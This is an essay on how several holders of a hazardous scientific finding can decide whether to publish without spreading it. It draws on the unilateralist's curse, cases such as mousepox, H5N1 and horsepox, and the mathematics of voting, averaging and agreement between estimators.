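# Judging dangerous ideas without revealing them: trusted third parties and private comparison

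## What has to be decided, and who may know what

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which also covers information that nobody has spread yet but somebody might. The term excludes false information, even when it is harmful.

The hazardous part can be a large body of detail or a single idea. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is hazardous because of its detail. The idea that a fission reaction might drive a bomb fits in one sentence, yet Bostrom points out that such an idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In a much-discussed case from biology, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported in 2001 that a mousepox virus with one added gene killed even vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards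 in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the worry that followed, which was that a similar change might let smallpox, a relative of mousepox, overcome its vaccine.

Often several people or organisations know the same hazardous information. Each one that could disclose it is a holder, and a holder's peers are the other holders whose judgement ought to count. They have to decide together whether to publish, and their discussion must not spread the secret. People have tried or proposed many ways to do this, from talking privately with a trusted colleague to using cryptography. Many involve an intermediary, a third party that receives secrets or opinions and returns only an agreed output such as "publish" or "withhold".

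### The costs of publishing and of keeping quiet

Disclosure is almost impossible to reverse. A laboratory that withholds a method can still publish it later, but nobody can make readers forget it once they have learned it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge.

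A milder case occurred in 2011, according to Lewis and colleagues, when the virologist Ron Fouchier described at a conference in Malta how his group had made the H5N1 bird flu virus, which does not pass reliably between people, contagious in a laboratory mammal. When the journal papers reached a US government advisory board, the board recommended against publication. By then, blocking publication could protect the details at most, since the audience in Malta already knew that the virus could be made contagious in this way. Lewis and colleagues argue that late attempts at secrecy can even make matters worse, because a public dispute over a paper draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches the experts fear.

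Although all this favours waiting when in doubt, waiting can also do harm, some of it just as permanent. The Australian government thought it safer to publish the mousepox result largely because another group might otherwise add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Those who favoured publishing the H5N1 research argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds.

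A botulism case from 2013 shows the drawbacks of withholding information. Scientists in California found that a sick infant carried bacteria producing an apparently new botulinum toxin, which the available antitoxins did not stop. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, they consulted several US agencies and then decided to publish the discovery without the genetic sequence. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit such data in a public database. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners, but also from laboratories that might have worked on a treatment, and KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported that nobody could independently confirm the claim.

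When other laboratories finally got the strain, they found a natural hybrid of two known toxins. Mouse experiments at the CDC, the US public health agency, indicated that the existing antitoxin gave protection, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). However, a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid far less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. So the first team's finding was real but probably overrated, and for more than a year few people could check it.

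Open warnings can also start defensive work. A recent example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists what happened in 2025 after scientists publicly raised the alarm: the UK government convened an expert meeting, Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester. The record of the UK meeting set out a need for new screening methods. It is much harder to find out whether the warning also gave anyone a bad idea. As a precedent, Lewis and colleagues cite al-Qaeda, which began a bioterror programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

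### Five laboratories

Each holder has to weigh these things against one another to form its estimate, a private judgement of the net value of disclosure. The estimate is positive if disclosure would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Real holders seldom have such a number, as Bostrom and colleagues concede about practical cases in general, but a number is still useful because it lets us see exactly where a group disagrees.

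Suppose that five laboratories, A to E, have each made the same hazardous finding. In invented units, where zero means that publishing and withholding come out equal, they estimate the value of publishing as follows:

| Laboratory | Estimate | What it would do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 | withhold |
| B | −0.4 | withhold |
| C | −1.9 | withhold |
| D | +0.3 | publish |
| E | −1.4 | withhold |

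Only D favours publication, and only slightly. But D can publish without anyone's consent, so if every laboratory acts on its own estimate, the finding comes out and the other four cannot stop it. Bostrom and colleagues call this general tendency the unilateralist's curse.

D need not be careless or selfish. It may know of a vaccine in development that the others have not heard of, or it may have missed an easy route to misuse that C spotted at once. The estimates alone do not show which is true, so the natural next step would be for the five to compare their reasons. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as a first remedy, but explain that it may not be possible. The parties may be unable to identify one another, and where the data are themselves hazardous, disclosing them may be the act in dispute.

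The two obstacles make each other worse. D would reveal nothing by describing the finding to A, which already has it, but D does not know that. If D guesses wrong and writes to a sixth laboratory that has never come across the finding, that laboratory becomes a sixth holder, with its own opinion and the power to publish.

The mousepox researchers did the usual thing and asked people they trusted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* records that they consulted Australian colleagues and two eminent smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of their research agency also contacted the government, which had no objection. Sharing the secret with a few reputable people probably did little harm, but the researchers could get an opinion about it only by telling more people.

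Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had no such circle at first. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that the idea of an atom bomb came to him in February 1939, after his own experiments on fission. He tried to put it out of his mind but kept worrying that other scientists, especially Germans, might not share his scruples. Rotblat (1985) later wrote that many scientists in other countries had gone through a similar thought process.

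Rotblat confided in a colleague, Ludwik Wertenstein, in Warsaw just before the invasion, according to CERN Courier, although Bostrom and colleagues say he told no one until the war broke out. In November 1939 he took the idea to James Chadwick, the physicist he worked under in Liverpool, according to OSTI's US government history *Joseph Rotblat*. Britain's work on the bomb followed. Towards the end of 1944, while at Los Alamos, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their project long before, and he resigned. His whole estimate had depended on what strangers knew and what they meant to do with it, and he had no way to ask them.

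Talking would not always be enough. Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreement often survives a full briefing and a joint discussion. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, former members of the US biosecurity advisory board report from long experience that well-meaning, informed people often could not agree, because risk and benefit are partly questions of value. If B fears a rare catastrophe and D cares more about patients who need a drug now, they can share every fact and still disagree about whether the net benefit is positive. They would then need a rule for deciding as well as a safe way to talk.

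### Four things that can be secret

The most obvious thing to protect is the content of the idea, such as a sequence, design or method. The California scientists withheld only the content, so anyone could still read that a new toxin existed, who had found it and how seriously they took it.

Even the existence of a finding can be worth hiding. Bostrom observes that merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will repeat it. Visible concealment can have a similar effect, because an adversary who notices it, for example when a laboratory suddenly stops publishing on one narrow topic, may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

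Who holds the secret can also be sensitive information. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for cases in which possessing information makes someone a target. In his example, the authorities falsely attributed the 1932 suicide of Stalin's second wife to appendicitis, which left the people who knew the real cause in grave danger. A laboratory is more likely to face theft or pressure. A list of the five laboratories would be useful to a spy even if it omitted their finding.

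Each holder's opinion may also need to be kept private. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found that a new policy of publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. D might not want to be known as the only laboratory that wanted to release a dangerous result. An opinion can also reveal something about the finding itself. If C is known for staying calm and puts the value of publishing at −1.9, anyone who sees the figure can guess that the finding is dangerous.

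One of these can stay secret after another has become public. After the Malta conference, the public knew that the H5N1 result existed and which group had produced it, but didn't know the exact mutations.

### Four tasks

The laboratories have to find one another, check that they are judging the same idea, combine their five private estimates into one decision, and abide by it.

**Finding the other holders** risks revealing that the idea exists and who holds it. Laboratory A cannot advertise for other holders without showing that there is something to hold. Some holders leave no public trace. Lewis and colleagues mention stories from the mousepox debate of researchers who got a worrying result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing, but who would still know what they had found.

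**Checking that they hold the same thing** risks revealing the content, because the direct way to compare two findings is to lay them side by side. It can also be unclear whether two findings are the same. A second virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, ran a different type of experiment on H5N1 and reached the same general conclusion as Fouchier. Whether that makes one secret or two depends on what a reader could do with each. With mousepox, part of the content was already in print. Ron Jackson, who co-wrote the mousepox paper, pointed to four earlier papers on pox viruses carrying the same gene. If B's version of a finding lacks the hardest step, B's −0.4 is an estimate of something else, and B and C may not disagree at all.

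**Combining the judgements** exposes opinions unless the method hides them. Someone must also decide whose opinions to include. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act may lean towards action, because some of those who thought the project a bad idea will have stopped developing the means. If a sixth laboratory had seen where the research was heading and dropped it, it would have no vote alongside the other five, even though its judgement might have been the most useful.

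**Getting the holders to abide by the result** depends more on commitment than on secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. They doubt whether the four should let the fifth vote.

Sincere people can end up in the fifth nation's position. Alistair Ramsay, a member of the mousepox team, told Physiology News that if the team had made its discovery after the anthrax attacks of 2001, the balance of opinion might have been against publishing, but that publishing would still have been right. If Laboratory D felt the same way, it could submit its +0.3 in good faith, learn that the group had decided to withhold, and publish the next morning.

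## Why separate judgements lead to too much disclosure

Laboratory D was the only one of the five to favour publication, perhaps because it made the biggest mistake in that direction. Bostrom and colleagues use a small model to show that a group should expect a mistake like this even if all its members are careful and want what is best for everyone. They also show that the danger grows quickly with the number of members.

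### How the error grows with the group

Let V* be the true value of publishing, which nobody knows. Each of N laboratories forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from a distribution F, where F(d) is the probability that an error is at most d.

Suppose that publishing would do harm, so that V* is negative. A laboratory correctly withholds as long as its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N laboratories withhold with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is

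1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* is −1, the average of the five estimates in the earlier example, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. F(1) is then about 0.841. A single laboratory would wrongly publish 15.9% of the time, and the chance that at least one of two laboratories would do so is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2%. The table gives the chances for more laboratories, and also for the opposite mistake, in which no laboratory publishes a useful finding with V* = +1.

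| Laboratories | Harmful finding (V* = −1) comes out | Useful finding (V* = +1) stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 0.000001% |

A useful finding stays secret only if every laboratory badly underestimates its value, because any one of them can publish it. A harmful finding gets published if just one laboratory badly overestimates its value. So when five laboratories each decide for themselves, they almost never withhold a useful finding, but they publish a harmful one more than half the time.

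This happens even if the laboratories are not optimists, since their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. As the group grows, the average estimate tends towards the truth, but the highest tends to rise further above it. The highest of five estimates will be about 1.2 too high on average, and the highest of ten about 1.5. D's error of 1.3 is therefore quite ordinary in a group of five. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a wrong release approaches certainty as N grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong a laboratory can be and V* lies beyond it.

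Giving each laboratory a veto would not solve the problem, because the most pessimistic one would then decide. If all five had to agree before anyone could publish, a useful finding with V* = +1 would stay secret 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed.

The figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If all five laboratories had relied on the same mistaken report about a vaccine, they would tend to be wrong together. If they all made exactly the same error, five laboratories would be no more dangerous than one.

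### Judging as if everyone else had said no

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a general remedy. It applies to people who act for the common good and who could each act, or block an action, alone. They should become less ready to do so, until the group as a whole can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. They could achieve this by talking or voting, but some methods need no communication and so could be useful to laboratories that cannot safely contact one another.

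One remedy comes from auctions. The highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth, an effect economists call the winner's curse, so a sensible bidder bids less than its own estimate. D can reason the same way without hearing from the other laboratories. Its decision makes a difference only if A, B, C and E all withhold, so it should ask what publication is worth in that case. If four equally competent laboratories have looked at the same finding and all decided against publishing, D has probably overlooked something.

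To turn this into a rule, D can publish only if its estimate exceeds some threshold T. The best threshold depends on how common harmful and useful findings are to begin with. Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, that errors do too, and that every agent uses the same threshold. The best T is the one that maximises

∫ v · p(v) · [1 − F(T − v)^N] dv

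Here v is a possible true value of the finding, and p(v) is how likely that value is. The bracket is the earlier formula with the threshold raised from zero to T, so it gives the chance that at least one laboratory publishes a finding worth v. The integral is the group's expected value from its rule, counting a withheld finding as zero.

The best threshold is zero for a single laboratory, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. At the best threshold, a laboratory whose estimate is exactly T expects publication to have zero value, assuming all the other estimates are lower. D's estimate of +0.3 would be too low to justify publication even with only one other laboratory.

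With four laboratories and a threshold of 1, this caution lowers the chance that a harmful finding with V* = −1 comes out from 49.9% to 8.8%, but raises the chance that a useful one with V* = +1 stays secret from 0.06% to 6.3%. That is a good tradeoff on these assumptions, but it would look worse in a field where most findings were useful. D also has to guess how many peers it has, which is hard when they don't reveal themselves.

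*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers a further complication, in which each laboratory sees only a good or a bad sign, not a number. Suppose the others publish whenever they see a good sign. D's choice then matters only if they all saw bad ones, so D should stay silent whatever it saw. But if every laboratory reasons like this, they all stay silent whatever they saw, and their silence is no longer evidence of bad signs. D should then trust its own sign again, which brings the argument back to where it started.

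Laboratories can reduce the problem by choosing at random whether to publish when they see a good sign. Each publishes with a fixed probability, set so that publishing and staying silent look equally good to it. In the essay's example, 15 agents have signs that are right 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each agent that sees a good sign should then publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful finding comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all 15 follow their own signs. Laboratories can therefore avoid the worst of the curse by reasoning well, but a majority vote would do far better, releasing the harmful finding less than 2% of the time.

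Real people may not manage even this much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a game theory paper, describes the winner's curse as robust in laboratory experiments. Many bidders bid so high that they lose money when they win. A "cursed" player ignores the connection between what the others do and what the object is worth. D would make the same mistake if it treated the other laboratories' silence as unrelated to the danger.

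Some evidence points the other way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms in US federal auctions bid quite rationally. But firms can learn from their losses, whereas a laboratory may face a decision like D's only once.

### Deferring without a discussion

A group can avoid these calculations by letting one arbitrary member decide. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else does nothing. The others may still think the decision is wrong, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". With V* = −1, the chance of a wrong release goes back to 15.9%, however large the group is. In the paper's comparison of strategies for five agents, this rule does nearly as well as the optimal threshold.

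The rule's weakness is that the outcome depends on one member's judgement. If D were the one to decide, the finding would come out, as it would without the rule. Bostrom and colleagues also think it very unlikely that people would accept such a norm. And laboratories that don't know of one another could hardly tell which of them should decide, whether the rule picked the tallest, the oldest or the first by some other measure.

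D could instead imagine a vote, and publish only if it thinks most of those able to publish would be in favour. If it guesses its peers' views correctly, it withholds. But people often assume that others agree with them, and D might too. Bostrom and colleagues still expect the rule to help somewhat, provided the most hopeful agents realise that they are unusually hopeful.

The votes of people who don't know the secret are harder to imagine. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way round this in a note to the 2013 version. A few HIV experts who know how to make the virus airborne could imagine that others knew too, then ask whether a majority of these informed people would want the method released in the actual world, where it is still a secret.

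Scientists can sometimes defer to an existing institution. After the mousepox paper and another on the synthesis of poliovirus, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for content that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice. Scientists have also created new procedures when they lacked one. In 1974 American microbiologists paused their experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the safety concerns together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite both examples, but warn that deferring to national law can recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for all the others.

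### The horsepox dispute

By the summer of 2016, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta had synthesised infectious horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Critics feared that publishing the method would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in 100 pursues work that all of them should have left alone.

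The paper's publication fits the model well. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected it before PLOS One published it in January 2018. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that at least one journal had raised biosecurity concerns. PLOS One gave the paper to a small review panel chaired by Grant McFadden, a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well. The panel discussed it by email for a couple of weeks without asking outside security experts. Everyone on the panel who commented concluded that the paper's scientific value outweighed the concerns.

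Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a paper needs only one willing journal to be published, however many others reject it. An author who can keep submitting will end up with the most favourable of several judgements. Screening by each journal separately can therefore lead to the excessive disclosure it is supposed to prevent.

The rest of the case fits less clearly, because experts disagree about whether publication did more harm than good. McFadden considered the technical advance fairly minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who sat on the World Health Organization's smallpox committee, told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

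*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concluded that the horsepox paper would help only highly experienced people, who would probably still need extra development work to recreate smallpox. Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, hoped they would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine and better tools against cancer and malaria (*Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, 2018). *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found that the case for the vaccine had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker commercial one.

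Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which paid for the work, also had a financial interest in it. The company stood to receive a US government voucher if regulators approved the vaccine, and could have sold the voucher for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans, a consultant to the company, told NPR that he would not gain personally from sales of the vaccine. In the model, everybody acts for the common good and harm comes only from honest error. But a company that profits from disclosure may disclose too much even if nobody else holds the information, and a rule to discount its own optimism will do little to restrain it.

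More discussion might have helped. Evans learned in 2014 that the CDC held a natural sample of horsepox, which the agency would have supplied for research. He decided it was unsuitable for a commercial vaccine because a forgotten restriction on its use might come up later. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he did not know about the sample until February 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about it earlier. He later shared Evans's worry about the sample's origins, so it is hard to say what an earlier conversation would have changed.

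Noyce and Evans report that they obtained institutional approvals and a legal review, informed the World Health Organization of their research interests, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. However, Inglesby notes that Evans did not seek approval from the organisation's smallpox committee, on which he sat, and that the committee heard about the work only when it was complete. Endy called the work "a unilateral act". Canadian officials could check whether the team had followed Canadian rules, but most of the people a smallpox outbreak would threaten live outside Canada.

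### Mavericks and whistle-blowers

History poses an obvious problem for the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They had already conceded in the 2013 version that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing for their argument.

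They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did damage, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting it. Or humanity may have been lucky. The 2013 version compares the long run of successes to a single large bet on science that happened to pay off, so even many successes would not show that the bet was wise.

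If luck explains the record, there is no reason to delay adopting the principle. If the curse was compensating for excessive deference, removing it helps only where people no longer defer too much. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has largely gone from science, where people win prizes for being original and first. That seems plausible for publishing results, but they don't measure it.

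Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case. The papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people cleared to read them presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider electorate that included outsiders, many of whom might have voted for release. This would allow the leak, but it somewhat weakens the principle, because a person who wants to publish can usually think of a public that would approve.

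A better answer may be to ask why the others were silent. A comment on an essay about the curse points out that many of those who could have leaked the papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was weak evidence that a leak would be bad for the public, because they were probably weighing other things, such as their careers and loyalties. D should defer to A, B, C and E only to the extent that they were trying to answer the same question as D. If it has good reason to think they kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, it can give their silence less weight. The danger is that someone convinced that disclosure is good will always find such a reason.

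The 2013 version also considers the worry that conformity helps already powerful groups. Bosses in a criminal cartel who each defer to the majority will hold the cartel together, when people outside it would be better off if one of them defected. Similarly, a group of laboratories or companies that agrees to keep its findings quiet could be protecting the public or itself.

### Where the curse matters

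Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already deals with much of the problem. Individual judgements can be biased without much harm if a later stage corrects them. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets likewise gain from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people consider worthless.

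He sees exceptions in rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. His example of an extreme risk is experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. He says their defenders relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, practices that scientists had developed for ordinary research. Hazardous information fits his exceptions because no later trial can undo a publication.

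*The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (Hornbein, 2020) is a more hostile response, which argues that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most areas. People already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to lawsuits and prison, and a general principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, whom their societies would have stopped. These examples count less against a principle limited to a few kinds of secret than against a general one, since none of them involved releasing information that could help someone kill large numbers of people.

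Hornbein allows for caution about sharing weapons technology, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone play at most a minor part. The American magazine The Progressive is a counterexample. In 1979 it published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which its staff had pieced together themselves. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff knew that this might help other countries build the weapon, but judged that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk. At the time, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret.

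Hornbein advises people who want others to hold back to argue from specific harms rather than a general rule. That is good advice in most disputes, but a critic of a hazardous paper may be unable to follow it. When Endy disputed the claim that the horsepox paper contained little that was new, he told NPR that he did not want to name the techniques that worried him, because that would draw attention to the most useful ones.

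## Pooling estimates without pooling the evidence

Endy could not safely explain what worried him about the horsepox paper, but he could still have given a numerical estimate of the risk. Similarly, each holder in a group can give an intermediary only its estimate, and the intermediary returns a verdict for the whole group. Suppose for now that the five laboratories have found one another, are judging the same finding and report honestly.

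### Voting and averaging

With V* = −1 and independent errors of standard deviation 1, each laboratory has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring publication. Under a majority vote, the finding comes out only if at least three of the five make that mistake. There are ten ways to pick three laboratories out of five and five ways to pick four, so the chance is

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 3.1%

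That compares with 57.8% when each laboratory acts alone. Averaging the estimates does better still, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. A true value of −1 would therefore appear positive only if the average error were more than 2.24 standard deviations too high, which happens 1.3% of the time.

A vote does worse because it ignores the size of each estimate, counting −0.1 the same as −1.9. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote in effect follows the median, the middle estimate. With five independent normal errors, the median has a standard deviation of about 0.54, so its typical error is larger than that of the average.

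Both methods rarely make the opposite mistake of keeping a useful finding (V* = +1) secret. This happens 3.1% of the time under a vote and 1.3% under averaging. It almost never happens when laboratories act alone, so pooling loses a few useful findings.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider agents who share all their information and act on their best joint estimate. In their model, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual estimates, because each one is the truth plus independent noise. The laboratories could therefore decide as well by sharing five numbers as by sharing all their files. This assumes that the noise is independent and that each number captures everything useful its laboratory knows.

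### When everyone makes the same mistake

The results so far for voting and averaging assume independent errors, but laboratories often learn from the same places, for example from one outdated review of vaccines. Let σ be the standard deviation of each error and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

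[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For five laboratories with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 3/5, so the standard deviation is 0.775, up from 0.447. A finding with V* = −1 is now wrongly released if the average is only 1.29 standard deviations too high, which happens 9.8% of the time. The table gives the chance of wrongly releasing such a finding.

| Method | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
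|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each of five acts alone | 57.8% | 41% |
| Majority vote of five | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Average of five | 1.3% | 9.8% |

Correlation makes separate action somewhat safer, but it takes away much of the benefit of pooling, and most of averaging's advantage over a vote.

Adding laboratories does not help much. As N grows, the variance of the average falls towards a floor of ρσ², here 0.5. A thousand laboratories would still wrongly publish 7.9% of the time, as often as two independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. By the formula above, five laboratories with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones.

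The correlation between real experts' errors is hard to estimate. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives correlations between judges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures measure agreement, and experts may agree because they are all correct, so their errors could be much less correlated. If the errors of our five laboratories had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would fail 13.8% of the time, hardly better than asking one laboratory.

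Adding one person with a different background may therefore be more useful than adding several more specialists in the same field. PLOS One's panel on the horsepox paper consulted no outside security experts. Its members could have been right, but their agreement was probably weaker evidence of that than agreement among people who had learned about the risks from different sources.

### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

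In a vote, nobody can learn from the other answers before giving their own. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two ideal reasoners who do learn from each other's answers cannot go on disagreeing if they started with the same prior probabilities. Once their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

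Suppose A puts the chance that someone will misuse the finding at 20% and D puts it at 60%. A can infer from D's figure that D has seen something worrying. If A considers this and still says 20%, D can infer that A has strong reassuring evidence, and should lower its own figure. They cannot both keep their original figures, because each would have to think the other was failing to respond to evidence.

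Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two such people can reach agreement. They take turns stating their current probability, and each revises after hearing the other. If each person's evidence is one of finitely many possibilities, they arrive at the same probability after a finite number of turns.

A review of the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads.

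Abigail says 90%. Benjamin infers that she saw heads, but she may have seen the same flip he did, in which case her figure adds nothing. He allows for both possibilities and moves to 94%, and Abigail does the same. Telling each other which flip they had seen would put them at 90% if it was the same flip and about 99% if it was not. Exchanging figures improved their estimate without showing whether they were counting the same evidence twice. Laboratories that may have read the same vaccine review have this problem too.

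Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two people in such a conversation will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree to within 25 percentage points at least three-quarters of the time.

The proof uses the average square of a person's estimate, which tends to grow as people learn and their estimates move away from the middle. As long as the two are still likely to disagree by more than ε, each message raises this average by more than δε². It cannot exceed 1, so only a limited number of messages can pass before they agree. Aaronson also showed that they can replace exact figures with two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an observer of the conversation would expect. This increases the number of messages by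 at most a constant factor. A similar result holds for larger groups.

Estimates that differ by only a percentage point may not be close enough when the subject is a rare catastrophe. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10 billion and one in 100. They nearly agree by Aaronson's measure, but one may see no reason for concern while the other wants to stop the research. The paper extends Aaronson's result to measures that count this as a large disagreement.

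Real conversations look very different. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will arrive by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect her reply to raise Bob's estimate to 90% on average, but few people go into an argument expecting that.

Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem concerns its assumption that people share a prior. This is demanding for a new hazard, since laboratories may have no past cases to give them a common starting point. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four more assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem does not state. One is that both people commonly know that they share a prior, and another is that they commonly know how each of them updates. Bostrom and colleagues add that whatever makes data hard to share may also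 make it hard to get everyone's honest estimate into common knowledge. The theorem also covers only probabilities, so B and D could agree on all of them and still disagree about values.

An intermediary who ran such an exchange would also have trouble knowing when to stop. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which two people take turns saying 25% until each has said it twice, then both move to 75%. Each repetition is informative because it rules out cases in which the speaker would have been certain. An intermediary who stopped as soon as the figures matched would have recorded 25%. The paper proves that any finite sequence of figures could come from two perfectly rational people, unless someone claims certainty and the next figure differs. So an intermediary cannot tell from the figures alone whether a stubborn laboratory is being unreasonable.

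### Two random bits

Even a lasting agreement can be useless. Suppose two researchers each hold one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the danger is real only if the bits match. The bits could stand for two parts of a method that are harmful only if they are compatible.

Each researcher puts the chance of danger at 50%, whichever bit she holds. Their estimates agree from the start, so they learn nothing by exchanging them, however many times they do it. But if either revealed her bit, the other would know for certain whether the danger was real. Frongillo and colleagues use a slightly different version of this example, which asks whether the bits differ.

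The researchers can easily make a bad decision this way. Suppose publishing is worth +2 if the bits differ and −1 if they match. Each researcher estimates its value at +0.5, the midpoint. A vote, an average or a median would favour publication, which would be harmful half the time. Neither researcher has reasoned badly, but their errors are always identical, so averaging cannot reduce them.

Frongillo and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing substitutes from complements. Two people's evidence consists of substitutes if each person's evidence is worth less to somebody who already has the other's. Two laboratories that have run similar tests on the same virus probably have substitutes. The two bits are complements, because each is worthless alone but together they are decisive. Frongillo and colleagues prove that people who nearly agree are also close to what they would believe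 if they shared everything, provided their evidence consists of substitutes and remains so whatever they reveal along the way. Estimates shared without reasons are therefore least reliable when the hazard comes from combining pieces that different holders have.

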